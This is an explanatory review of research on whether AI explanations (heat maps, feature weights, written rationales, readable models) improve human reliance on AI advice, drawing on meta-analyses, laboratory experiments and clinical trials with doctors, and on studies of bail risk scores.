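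Their argument is discouraging for many high-stakes decisions. A biopsy can verify a cancer diagnosis, but a red patch usually can't. When a judge has to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, nothing available at the time can verify the answer. For such cases, Fok and Weld question the usual definition of appropriate reliance. Two loan applicants may have identical records and get the same recommendation, yet one repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, the lender should have followed the advice for one and rejected it for the other, although she had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld would prefer to call reliance appropriate when a person follows whichever is more likely to be right, her own judgment or the AI's. To do that, she needs to know how well she and the AI have each performed on similar cases, which an explanation of one output rarely shows.

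### Readable models or post-hoc explanations

Rudin would avoid the problem of faithfulness by using models that people can read. She argues that a post-hoc explanation can't match a complicated model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

Even an explanation that predicts a model's outputs well may give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simpler model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history.

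Complexity also causes mistakes that an explanation may not reveal. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their records. The score also doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They could see it if the formula were public.

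Her alternative is a model with three rules. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. The model was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

Rudin rejects DARPA's assumption that more explainable models are less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods her team compared differed in accuracy by no more than 1%. Readable results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the method did. Her evidence is strongest for records made up of meaningful variables, such as age or past offences. She believes that image models can be made partly readable without losing accuracy, but concedes that readability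 is much harder to define for them.

She also admits that readable models can take more computing and expertise to build, and that companies may earn less from a formula anyone can copy. She suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require companies to report how accurate a readable alternative would be.

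Post-hoc explanations can also contradict each other. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) used four methods to explain one prediction about one person's income. SHAP gave a large role to the first of 12 features, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the largest role to the ninth. In a set of German credit records, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. They argue that no one can say which explanation is correct, because a complicated model has no single true reason for its output.

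In another test, they used SHAP to explain two versions of a breast cancer classifier. One was 96% accurate, and the other had been trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, so its predictions were worthless. The two versions' explanations were hard to tell apart.

This freedom of choice allows manipulation. A bank that wants to protect a loan refusal from challenge can try several methods and settings and use the explanation that suits it best. It can also change the group of people SHAP compares the applicant with. In a simple example with two features, this change moved almost all the weight from one feature to the other. An inspector with access to the model would do better to ignore the bank's explanations and test the model's decisions directly, for example by checking whether the model treats men and women differently.

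Bordt and colleagues limit their conclusion to situations where the two sides' interests conflict. They regard medical diagnosis as largely cooperative, because the company that makes the software and the doctor who uses it both want good diagnoses. But the company also wants to sell its software, and a reassuring heat map may help sales. Even an honest company has to pick one explanation method, and the doctor won't see what other methods would have highlighted.

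In reply, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring's *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that an explanation can be useful without copying the model's reasoning. Human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and people rely on them anyway. Scientists also learn from simplified models that are literally false. Similarly, an approximate explanation may help a doctor predict how the software's output would change if a patient's data changed. The paper cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists with heat maps were more likely to follow correct advice and overrule wrong advice.

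The comparison with human experts is only partly convincing. A doctor can question a colleague further, but not a heat map. She will also stop trusting a colleague who often gives bad reasons, whereas the maker of a heat map may never learn that it misled her. Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations are not enough, and would combine them with facts about the system's reliability, training data and known weaknesses. Those facts might help the doctor even without the heat map.

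Readable models also give people less help in deciding when to rely on AI than Rudin's argument might suggest. The studies Fok and Weld cite found no significant difference between the decisions people made with readable models and those they made with post-hoc explanations. Rudin's three rules show why. A judge can see exactly why the model predicts that a 22-year-old with two previous offences will be arrested again. But the same reason applies to every 22-year-old with two previous offences, including those who are never arrested again, so it doesn't help the judge identify the wrong predictions.

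## Do explanations improve reliance in controlled experiments?

People who get AI advice with an explanation usually make better decisions than people who get no advice. But they do hardly any better than people who get the same advice without the explanation. Many studies seem to disagree about explanations because they compared them with different baselines.

### Explained advice compared with what?

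The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) averaged the results of 33 studies in which people classified cases with the help of AI advice that came with explanations. Because the studies used different tasks, Haag converted each result into a standardised difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). For example, if doctors' scores on a set of X-rays have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.5 is a gap of 6 points.

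Explained advice improved performance by 0.52 (about 6 points in this example) compared with no AI, but by only 0.09 (about 1 point) compared with unexplained advice. Most of the benefit therefore came from the advice rather than the explanations.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, some with explanations and some without. They used a stricter standard, comparing people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two (Hedges' g = -0.23), but better than people alone (g = 0.64).

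A single experiment can produce both results. Vaccaro and her colleagues describe one by Cabrera and colleagues, in which people alone identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI alone with 73%, and the two together with 69%. Together they did 14 points better than people alone but 4 points worse than the AI alone. A hospital would care about the gain if it had to leave the decision to a doctor, and about the loss if it could let the software decide by itself.

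| Comparison | Pooled result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI advice against no AI | 0.52 better | Haag |
| People with AI, explained or not, against people alone | 0.64 better | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Explained AI advice against unexplained AI advice | 0.09 better | Haag |
| People with AI against the better of people alone and AI alone | 0.23 worse | Vaccaro and colleagues |

Only a comparison between AI advice with and without explanations isolates what the explanations add. A company that compares doctors using its explainable software with doctors working unaided will probably find an improvement, but it could have found nearly the same improvement without the explanations.

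Vaccaro and colleagues also checked whether people and AI did better together when the AI's output came with explanations. They found no significant difference and suggested that researchers pay less attention to explanations. Their check is weaker evidence than Haag's because the results with and without explanations often come from different experiments, with different tasks and AI systems, while Haag used studies that had their own comparison groups.

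Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. When people were more accurate, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, for example, participants identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with an AI that scored 73%. When the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and her colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people benefit least from choosing between their own judgement and the AI's when they most need its help.

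In a third meta-analysis, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. Explainability accounted for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.2 squared). Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in the abstract, but it is weak by the scale they use in the text. The finding gives only modest support even to the simple argument in the press that people will trust AI once it explains itself, and it does not show whether people trusted the right answers.

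### How much of the small gain is real?

Haag's estimate of 0.09 is probably too high. He rated each study's risk of bias based on problems such as describing random assignment poorly or excluding many participants from the analysis. In the studies with a low risk of bias, explanations improved on unexplained advice by 0.05, which could easily be chance. The gain was 0.11 in the studies with some concerns and 0.28 in the few with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07, with a margin of error that just included zero.

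However, some of the advice that Haag counted as unexplained came with a confidence score. If these scores helped people, the analysis would understate how much explanations help compared with a bare answer.

No kind of explanation clearly did best. Compared with unexplained advice, feature weights and similar methods improved performance by 0.11, example cases improved it by 0.07, and counterfactual explanations worsened it by 0.02. The margins of error overlap so much that these differences may be due to chance.

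In most of these experiments, explanations apparently made little difference either way. The near-zero average doesn't seem to come from large successes and large failures cancelling out. When Haag removed the five most unusual of 68 comparisons between explained and unexplained advice, the average stayed at about 0.1, and most of the variation between studies disappeared.

Even a real gain in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that people have become better at judging when to rely on the AI. If the AI is more accurate than they are, they can also gain by following it more often. According to *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), this happened in the earlier studies where explanations had helped. In all of them, the AI alone was more accurate than either the people alone or the people and AI together.

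Bansal and his colleagues used an AI about as accurate as their participants, which is a fairer test of whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. If a doctor and her software are equally accurate on yes-or-no questions, each is right in half of their disagreements, so she gains nothing by following the software more often unless she picks the right cases.

Across three sets of tasks, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. Explanations did not increase this gain, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

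*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) separates three things that an understandable model might improve: how well people can predict its output, how closely they follow it, and whether they notice its mistakes. Improving one need not improve the others, and a single accuracy score can't reveal this. The radiologists in DARPA's programme, for example, learned to predict the software's output more accurately than they could predict whether the patient had a collapsed lung.

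### What happens when the AI disagrees?

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) recorded how often people gave up their own answer for the AI's. They analysed the answers of 283 people from Prolific, a website for paid studies, who predicted whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out. Each participant saw the grades, family background and debts of 15 students. They answered once alone and again after seeing the AI's prediction, which was right for 11 of the 15. Nobody told them whether their answers were correct.

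One group saw only the prediction. The other three also saw how much each fact about the student contributed to it, shown as coloured highlights in the data table, as a bar chart or as a written description.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. They switched 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, slightly below the 73% they would have scored by accepting every prediction.

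The written descriptions raised people's odds of switching by a factor of about 6.5 and the bar charts by a factor of about 4.9, although the margins of error were very wide. All three kinds of explanation contained the same sort of information, so the format seems to have persuaded people more than the content did.

The table shows how often people switched, depending on whether they had used AI before.

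| Explanation and participants | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written description, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Written description, experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

People without experience followed the written descriptions almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Experienced people were more selective with written descriptions, but with bar charts they switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong. The subgroups were small, and the researchers did not test the differences between them statistically.

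Many participants barely read the explanations. As an attention check, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants shown it did not follow it. The AI had agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, and participants generally spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them. An explanation is therefore unlikely to expose a mistake that the person and the AI have both made.

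Spillner and her colleagues had planned a different study, and they analysed these data to find out why their assumptions had failed. They also changed the AI partway through. The groups with no explanation or with highlights received predictions the researchers had scripted, while the groups with written descriptions or charts received a real model's predictions. This change may partly explain the difference between formats.

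*Right, No Matter Why* (2023) found a similar result for health claims. People rated how strongly they believed each claim before and after an AI fact-checked it. Fact-checks with bad explanations changed their beliefs about as much as fact-checks with no explanation. More plausible explanations were somewhat more persuasive, but the quality of the explanation mattered much less than whether the AI gave an opinion at all.

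### Does the explanation add anything to the answer?

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed participants the AI's answer and its explanation one at a time to see what each contributed. They gave 27 master's students up to 16 visual puzzles, each a grid of patterns with one panel missing and eight panels to choose from. The students first answered alone. They could change their answer after seeing the AI's, and again after seeing an explanation, which was either a heat map or a short rationale written by a language model. They earned 10 shekels for each correct answer.

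| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any AI advice | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved only the students' accuracy, and the explanation raised only their confidence. In a hospital, extra confidence without better accuracy could do harm, because a doctor who feels sure of a diagnosis has less reason to order another test.

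DARPA had reported that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. Cohen and her colleagues looked for this effect but did not find it. When the AI was wrong, the students were right 34% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation. But the experiment had only 27 students, so it could have missed a modest effect. No students tried the puzzle a third time without an explanation, so some of the extra confidence may have come from having longer to think.

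The researchers then gave similar puzzles to 100 students in five groups of 20. They chose ten puzzles so that the AI was right on six. Students without AI got 24.6% right. Groups that saw the AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a heat map, a written rationale or the AI's probability for each option made no significant difference.

A third experiment had a very different result. Eighty students answered ten logic questions from the Law School Admission Test, with advice from ChatGPT-5 that was again right on six. Those who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, while those who also read its rationales got 72.5%. Students who instead read explanations by human experts, which Cohen and her colleagues took from Bansal's study, got 55.5%.

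The improvement came from both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice more often. On the six questions that ChatGPT-5 got right, students with rationales answered correctly 89.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those without. On the four it got wrong, they answered correctly 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5%. Over the ten questions, that is about 1.6 more correct answers per student from accepting good advice and 0.8 more from rejecting bad advice.

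Supporters of explanations hope for this pattern, and it appeared with an AI whose answers alone would have scored 60%. But no group answered these questions without AI, so the experiment can't show whether the students and the AI together beat the students alone. The paper also reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for recovery from the AI's mistakes. One of them may be a copying error, so it's unclear how strong the evidence is for the improvement in catching mistakes. Even with rationales, the students left more than half of the AI's wrong answers uncorrected.

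Cohen and her colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones. A reader can compare a written argument with the passage it is about, but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. Their result also fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when people can use them to verify the answer. But the experiments differed in other ways, including the AI model and the quality of its explanations, so the researchers can't say which difference mattered.

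### Easy decisions and hard ones

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations help people with difficult decisions. They asked 200 university graduates to read short biographies and decide whether each described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested an answer above every biography. For 97 participants, it also highlighted the words that, according to LIME, counted most for and against its suggestion.

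The researchers measured difficulty by how far people disagreed when they had no AI. If *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular of the five answers, then:

difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8

The score is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the answers are spread evenly, as they would be if everyone guessed. A biography on which 84% of people agree scores 0.2, and one on which 52% agree scores 0.6. Because the score depends only on agreement, a decision can count as easy even if most people get it wrong.

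Zhang and colleagues then looked at 14 biographies that the AI had misclassified. Participants followed the wrong suggestion much more often as difficulty increased. Highlighting reduced this overreliance on the easiest biographies, but the benefit shrank as the decisions got harder. On the hardest biographies, people with highlighting followed the wrong suggestion slightly more often than people without it.

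The likely reason is that someone who already knows the answer can see that the AI has highlighted the wrong words. Someone who is unsure whether a biography describes a physician or a surgeon has nothing to compare the highlighting with. Similarly, red highlighting over a scar may confirm that the software is wrong to a doctor who recognizes the scar, but may look like a reason to suspect cancer to one who doesn't.

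The evidence for this pattern is only suggestive. The effect of highlighting varied with difficulty, but this variation was only just statistically significant. When the researchers grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard, and allowed for how often people made the same mistakes without AI, they found no significant effect of highlighting in any group. Wrong advice also misled people on easy decisions, with or without highlighting.

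Vasconcelos and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since explanations reduced overreliance in their experiments when the mazes were harder. But the tasks in the two studies were difficult in different ways. A large maze takes more effort than a small one, but it has a clear solution that people can check. An ambiguous biography is hard because more than one answer is plausible, even though it takes no longer to read than a clear one, and extra effort may not show which answer is right.

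High-stakes decisions can be difficult in either way. A lawyer searching 400 pages of records for one inconsistent date faces a task like the maze, and an AI that points to the page could save her hours. A judge predicting whether a defendant will reoffend faces a task more like the ambiguous biography. Zhang and his colleagues think that highlighting would be most useful for people who supervise many easy decisions, such as clear-cut content moderation cases, and that difficult diagnoses need a different kind of help.

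### What laboratory experiments leave open

Most participants in this research have little reason to be careful. Zhang's participants received £2, plus one penny for each correct answer. At their average pay of £8.06 an hour, a penny was worth about five seconds of their time, so checking a suggestion for longer than that cost them more than they could earn from it. Their overreliance may have been a reasonable response to the payment. But Cohen's students earned far more for each answer, and explanations still did not help them with the visual puzzles.

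The participants also usually lack expertise. Spillner's participants were not specialists in supporting students, although many were students themselves. A specialist might notice that an explanation makes no sense when a layperson would accept it. Vaccaro and her colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, but that is only indirect evidence about explanations. Studies of doctors and other professionals are a better test.

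Researchers often make the AI less accurate than a real product would be, because they need it to make mistakes they can study. If an AI is right 98% of the time, about three-quarters of people who judge 15 cases will never see it make a mistake. Spillner's team found that simple models could predict students' results with more than 95% accuracy, so it limited its own model to 73%. But a doctor whose software fails once in 50 scans may check it less carefully than someone who sees an error every few minutes, and an explanation could also affect them differently.

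The AI systems are also old or simple. Zhang's model used word counts, and Vaccaro and her colleagues pooled only experiments that had appeared by June 2023. Results on the law school questions suggest that later language models can give more useful explanations, but their explanations may also make wrong answers more convincing.

The length of the experiments may matter most. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro's team had used. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only ten of the papers included feedback on which answers were correct. Without feedback, people have little chance to learn what an explanation looks like when the AI is wrong.

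Berger and his colleagues compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, as Vaccaro's team had. The combination did worse by 0.31 when people got explanations but no feedback, and better by 0.30 when they got both. Feedback made no clear difference when the AI gave no explanations, which suggests that people learned something from the explanations rather than just learning how accurate the AI was.

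This is a hopeful result, but only 24 of the 172 results with explanations also involved feedback, and their average could still be zero or slightly negative. No experiment randomly assigned who got feedback, so people who got it may have done better for another reason, such as an easier task. Berger and his colleagues call for experiments that test this directly.

If they are right, the benefit of explanations will depend on how much people learn about the outcomes of their decisions. A radiologist who gets biopsy results can compare them with what the software highlighted and gradually learn which highlights to distrust. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether an applicant she rejected would have repaid, so explanations could remain almost useless to her.

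Spillner, Cohen and Zhang also decided for their participants when the AI would give advice, so their experiments can't show whether explanations affect the decision to ask for it.

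## Do explanations help doctors, judges, lenders and recruiters?

In several trials with clinicians, AI advice with explanations helped little more than the advice alone. The clinicians still followed much of the wrong advice, even though doctors know far more about disease than the crowdworkers in most experiments and should be better at noticing when an explanation makes no medical sense. The evidence on judges, lenders and recruiters is thinner, and much of it comes from people who don't do those jobs.

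### Biased advice on respiratory failure

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations keep a faulty AI from misleading clinicians. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs suddenly cannot meet the body's needs. The descriptions included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

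The clinicians assessed two patients without AI, as a baseline, and six more with an AI's advice. For three of the six, the advice came from a standard model, and for the other three it came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an explanation with the advice and 231 to see the advice alone.

Malcom and Smith describe the explanation as a heat map on the X-ray in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an account from the University of Michigan, where the team worked. One biased model gave any patient aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density common at that age. A clinician who saw bones highlighted therefore had good reason to doubt the model's pneumonia estimate.

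| Advice | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points | Margin of error for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | | |
| Standard AI | 75.9% | 2.9 better | 0.5 to 5.2 better |
| Standard AI with heat map | 77.4% | 4.4 better | 2.0 to 6.9 better |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | 11.3 worse | 7.2 to 15.5 worse |
| Biased AI with heat map | 63.9% | 9.1 worse | 4.9 to 13.2 worse |

Biased advice did about four times as much harm as standard advice did good. Heat maps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to biased advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clinicians could have avoided the whole loss by ignoring the biased advice.

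Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heat maps did not mitigate the harm. Their data are a little less definite, because given the margin of error, the heat maps could have done anything from increasing the harm by 2.7 points to reducing it by 7.2 points, which is more than half. The heat maps also seem to have added 1.5 points to the benefit of standard advice, but the margins of error for the two groups overlap heavily.

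The heat maps probably failed because clinicians had to see that the colour lay on the bones and then realise that the model was using signs of old age as a shortcut for diagnosing pneumonia. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Someone who has never heard of such shortcuts may see only an oddly placed patch of colour.

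The averages also suggest that unexplained advice does more good than harm if fewer than about one prediction in five is as biased as the biased ones in the experiment (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3)). With heat maps the limit is about one in three, although the difference between these limits is as uncertain as the results behind it. To use either limit, a hospital would need to know how often its software was biased, which it could not learn from one patient's heat map.

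### Boxes or example images

In 2022, 220 physicians in the United States each read eight chest X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI tool as good as an expert. Radiologists had actually prepared the suggestions, which were right for six of the eight X-rays. As an explanation, about half the physicians saw a box around the area that supposedly led to the diagnosis, and the rest saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's own.

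The researchers called the box a local explanation and the typical X-ray a global one. But the typical X-ray didn't show physicians where the tool tended to fail, so it was closer to an explanation by example.

When the AI's advice was right, physicians shown boxes made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those shown example images. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. On a normal X-ray that the tool wrongly labelled as pneumonia, 6 of 28 physicians shown a box gave the right answer, compared with 11 of 28 shown an example image.

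The boxes seem to have worked by making physicians quicker to agree. Physicians who saw boxes spent about 19 seconds on the advice instead of 23, and moved towards it faster whether it was right or wrong. They did not rate the advice as measurably more useful and were no more confident in their diagnoses, so a hospital that asked its doctors which explanation they preferred could have missed the effect.

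The experiment had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than none. The physicians also didn't record a diagnosis before they saw the advice, so they might have made some of their errors on the cases with wrong advice anyway, though a failure rate of about three in four is high for a group of 220 that included 132 radiologists.

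### Doses for patients with sepsis

Many treatment decisions, unlike most diagnoses, have no right answer that researchers can check. For example, doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with fluids and with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, but they disagree widely about the doses. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe both for 16 patients described on a computer.

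For some patients, the doctors got no help. For others, they saw what other doctors had prescribed, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the facts that most influenced them. The AI was trained on the records of about 17,000 intensive care patients. The researchers compared prescriptions for the same patient with and without each kind of help.

| Information shown | Average shift in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) |
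|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice changed what doctors prescribed, and adding an explanation made no further difference. Seeing other doctors' prescriptions had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. Because nobody knows the best dose for these patients, the experiment can't show whether the changes were improvements.

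An explanation that leaves average reliance unchanged could still be useful if it made doctors follow good advice more and bad advice less. Nagendran and colleagues could not detect this. They suggest that the advice alone may already have persuaded everyone it could, or that a list of factors was too simple to persuade anyone else. Some doctors said the listed factors did not seem physiologically plausible.

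Those comments point to a difficulty for designers of such systems. An AI can be valuable because it finds patterns that doctors miss, but a doctor who judges its explanations by what she already knows may reject those patterns. If the explanations contain only familiar reasons, they will be easier to accept, but she may learn less from them.

The doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness. Their ratings were unrelated to how closely their prescriptions followed the doses the AI recommended with an explanation.

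*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a sepsis study designed to be more realistic, using a physical simulation. Doctors wrote a prescription, saw the AI's suggestion and could then revise the prescription. They changed the dose of at least one drug in 105 of 228 trials (46%). Some of the suggestions were unsafe. Doctors whose first doses were far from the average were not measurably more likely to accept unsafe advice, so a hospital could not easily use unusual prescribing to identify the doctors most at risk of accepting it.

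### Explanations in a dermatologist's own terms

Heat maps and lists of factors may just be poor explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI that diagnoses melanoma from features that dermatologists already use, such as grey patterns or thick branching lines. Melanoma is a dangerous skin cancer that can look like a harmless mole. The AI searches a magnified photograph for these features and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It shows the doctor the name of each feature it finds and an outline around it.

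This design avoids part of the problem with post-hoc explanations because the named features determine the diagnosis, although the network that detects each feature is still opaque. The design also doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy, contrary to DARPA's assumption that explainable systems would perform worse. The system's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles it gets right) was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary model.

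The researchers tested the system with 116 clinicians from several countries. The clinicians diagnosed images first without the AI, then with its diagnosis, and finally with both its diagnosis and its explanation.

| Stage | Clinicians' balanced accuracy | Agreement with the AI | Agreement when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66.2% | | |
| AI's diagnosis | 72.3% | 77.1% | 63.0% |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 73.2% | 79.5% | 67.9% |

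The AI's diagnosis alone improved clinicians' accuracy by about six points. Adding the explanation improved it by less than one more point, which could be chance. The explanation made clinicians agree with the AI slightly more often. It also appeared to increase their agreement with the AI's mistakes by almost five points, but the AI made too few mistakes for the researchers to be sure.

Explanations changed clinicians' attitudes much more than their decisions. Their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% and their trust in the AI's decisions by about 18%, but their accuracy did not clearly improve. Confidence also rose without a clear gain in accuracy among the students who solved visual puzzles for Cohen and her colleagues. Chanda and colleagues still present the increases as progress, since doctors may be more willing to adopt a system they trust.

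The clinicians' trust also did not rise with the AI's confidence. In the last stage, the system also displayed how confident it was in each diagnosis. The clinicians' average trust was 6.95 out of 10 when the AI was confident and 6.96 when it was not. They trusted a melanoma diagnosis somewhat more when the AI named the features they had picked out themselves. This is sensible if the doctor is right, but shared reasons can also reassure a doctor who has made the same mistake as the AI.

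All the clinicians went through the stages in the same order, so practice may account for some of the changes in the last stage. The experiment introduced the confidence display and the explanations together, so it cannot separate their effects.

Clinicians with more experience of examining magnified skin images tended to gain slightly more from the explanations. Those who rarely examined such images had the highest accuracy with the plain diagnosis, and their accuracy fell the most when explanations were added. An explanation in expert terms may be useful mainly to doctors who could have found the features it describes themselves.

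### Where explanations did help

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists were more accurate when AI advice came with explanations. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring cite it in defence of post-hoc explanations. The radiologists decided whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion, an abnormal spot that might be a tumour. Those who got unexplained advice had a balanced accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 83.8% for those who also got explanations. The gain of 4.7 points is unlikely to be chance, but it has a wide margin of error, from 1.1 to 8.3.

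Both groups found 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the improvement must have come from healthy lungs. The group with explanations correctly cleared about 77% of these, and the other group about 68%. This is consistent with explanations helping radiologists dismiss false alarms but not drawing their attention to tumours the software missed. Patients would have fewer unnecessary follow-up scans and biopsies, but no more cancers would be found.

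The difference in tasks may explain why these radiologists gained more than the clinicians with the respiratory patients. A radiologist can verify a heat map by looking for a spot in the marked place, so Fok and Weld would expect it to help her. The cause of respiratory failure depends on the patient's history and blood tests as well as the X-ray, so checking one patch of the image tells a clinician much less. Expertise may also have contributed, because radiologists specialize in reading X-rays and hospital doctors are generalists.

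Some favourable results are only weak evidence that explanations help people decide when to rely on AI. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the participants saw only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. An explanation that persuaded people to accept all advice would also have appeared to help. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend testing different kinds of AI error.

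Other studies measure only trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found a positive link between explanations and clinicians' trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. Two found little or no effect, and one was unclear. In one of the seven, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust. Such answers are a weak guide to behaviour, as the doctors who prescribed for sepsis show.

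A broader review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), covers 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of imaging AI. The reviewers excluded another 90 papers at the last stage because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. They called the evidence methodologically fragile and classed any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

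Ud Din and colleagues report that heat maps and similar methods often improve clinicians' opinions of an AI, but their effect on decisions is less clear. In several studies, examples and explanations based on medical concepts improved both opinions and decisions. The larger experiments give only mixed support for ranking these explanations above heat maps. Although Chanda's system used medical concepts, it did not significantly improve accuracy. When the AI's advice was correct, the physicians who saw example images did worse than those who saw boxes.

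The type of explanation may mainly affect which errors a doctor can find. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists discussed explanations from an AI that judges how far a cancer has spread. One type let them check whether the AI had identified real lesions, but not whether it had drawn the right conclusion from them. They most trusted another type, which matched their clinical reasoning but took more mental effort. Both could be useful, but a doctor who checks only the lesions could approve the wrong stage.

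### Judges and bail

US judges often have to decide whether to release a defendant until trial. They may see a computer-generated estimate of the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. A judge might hope that an explanation of the estimate would at least show whether the system was unfair.

In *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) showed how such an explanation can mislead. They built a bail model that used race and gender, and produced explanations that closely imitated its outputs without mentioning either. Participants with relevant expertise were more willing to trust the model when they saw these explanations than when they saw that it used race and gender. The explanations could leave out race and still match the outputs because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race, the same problem that Rudin identified in ProPublica's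 analysis of COMPAS. Participants gave their opinion of the model but did not decide real cases, so the result is more relevant to whether a court would adopt such a system than to how a judge would use its advice.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence on how a judge uses a risk score. It analysed a field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge saw each defendant's score and tracked the defendants' later behaviour. The score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on that behaviour. There were hints that it led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom it classed as risky.

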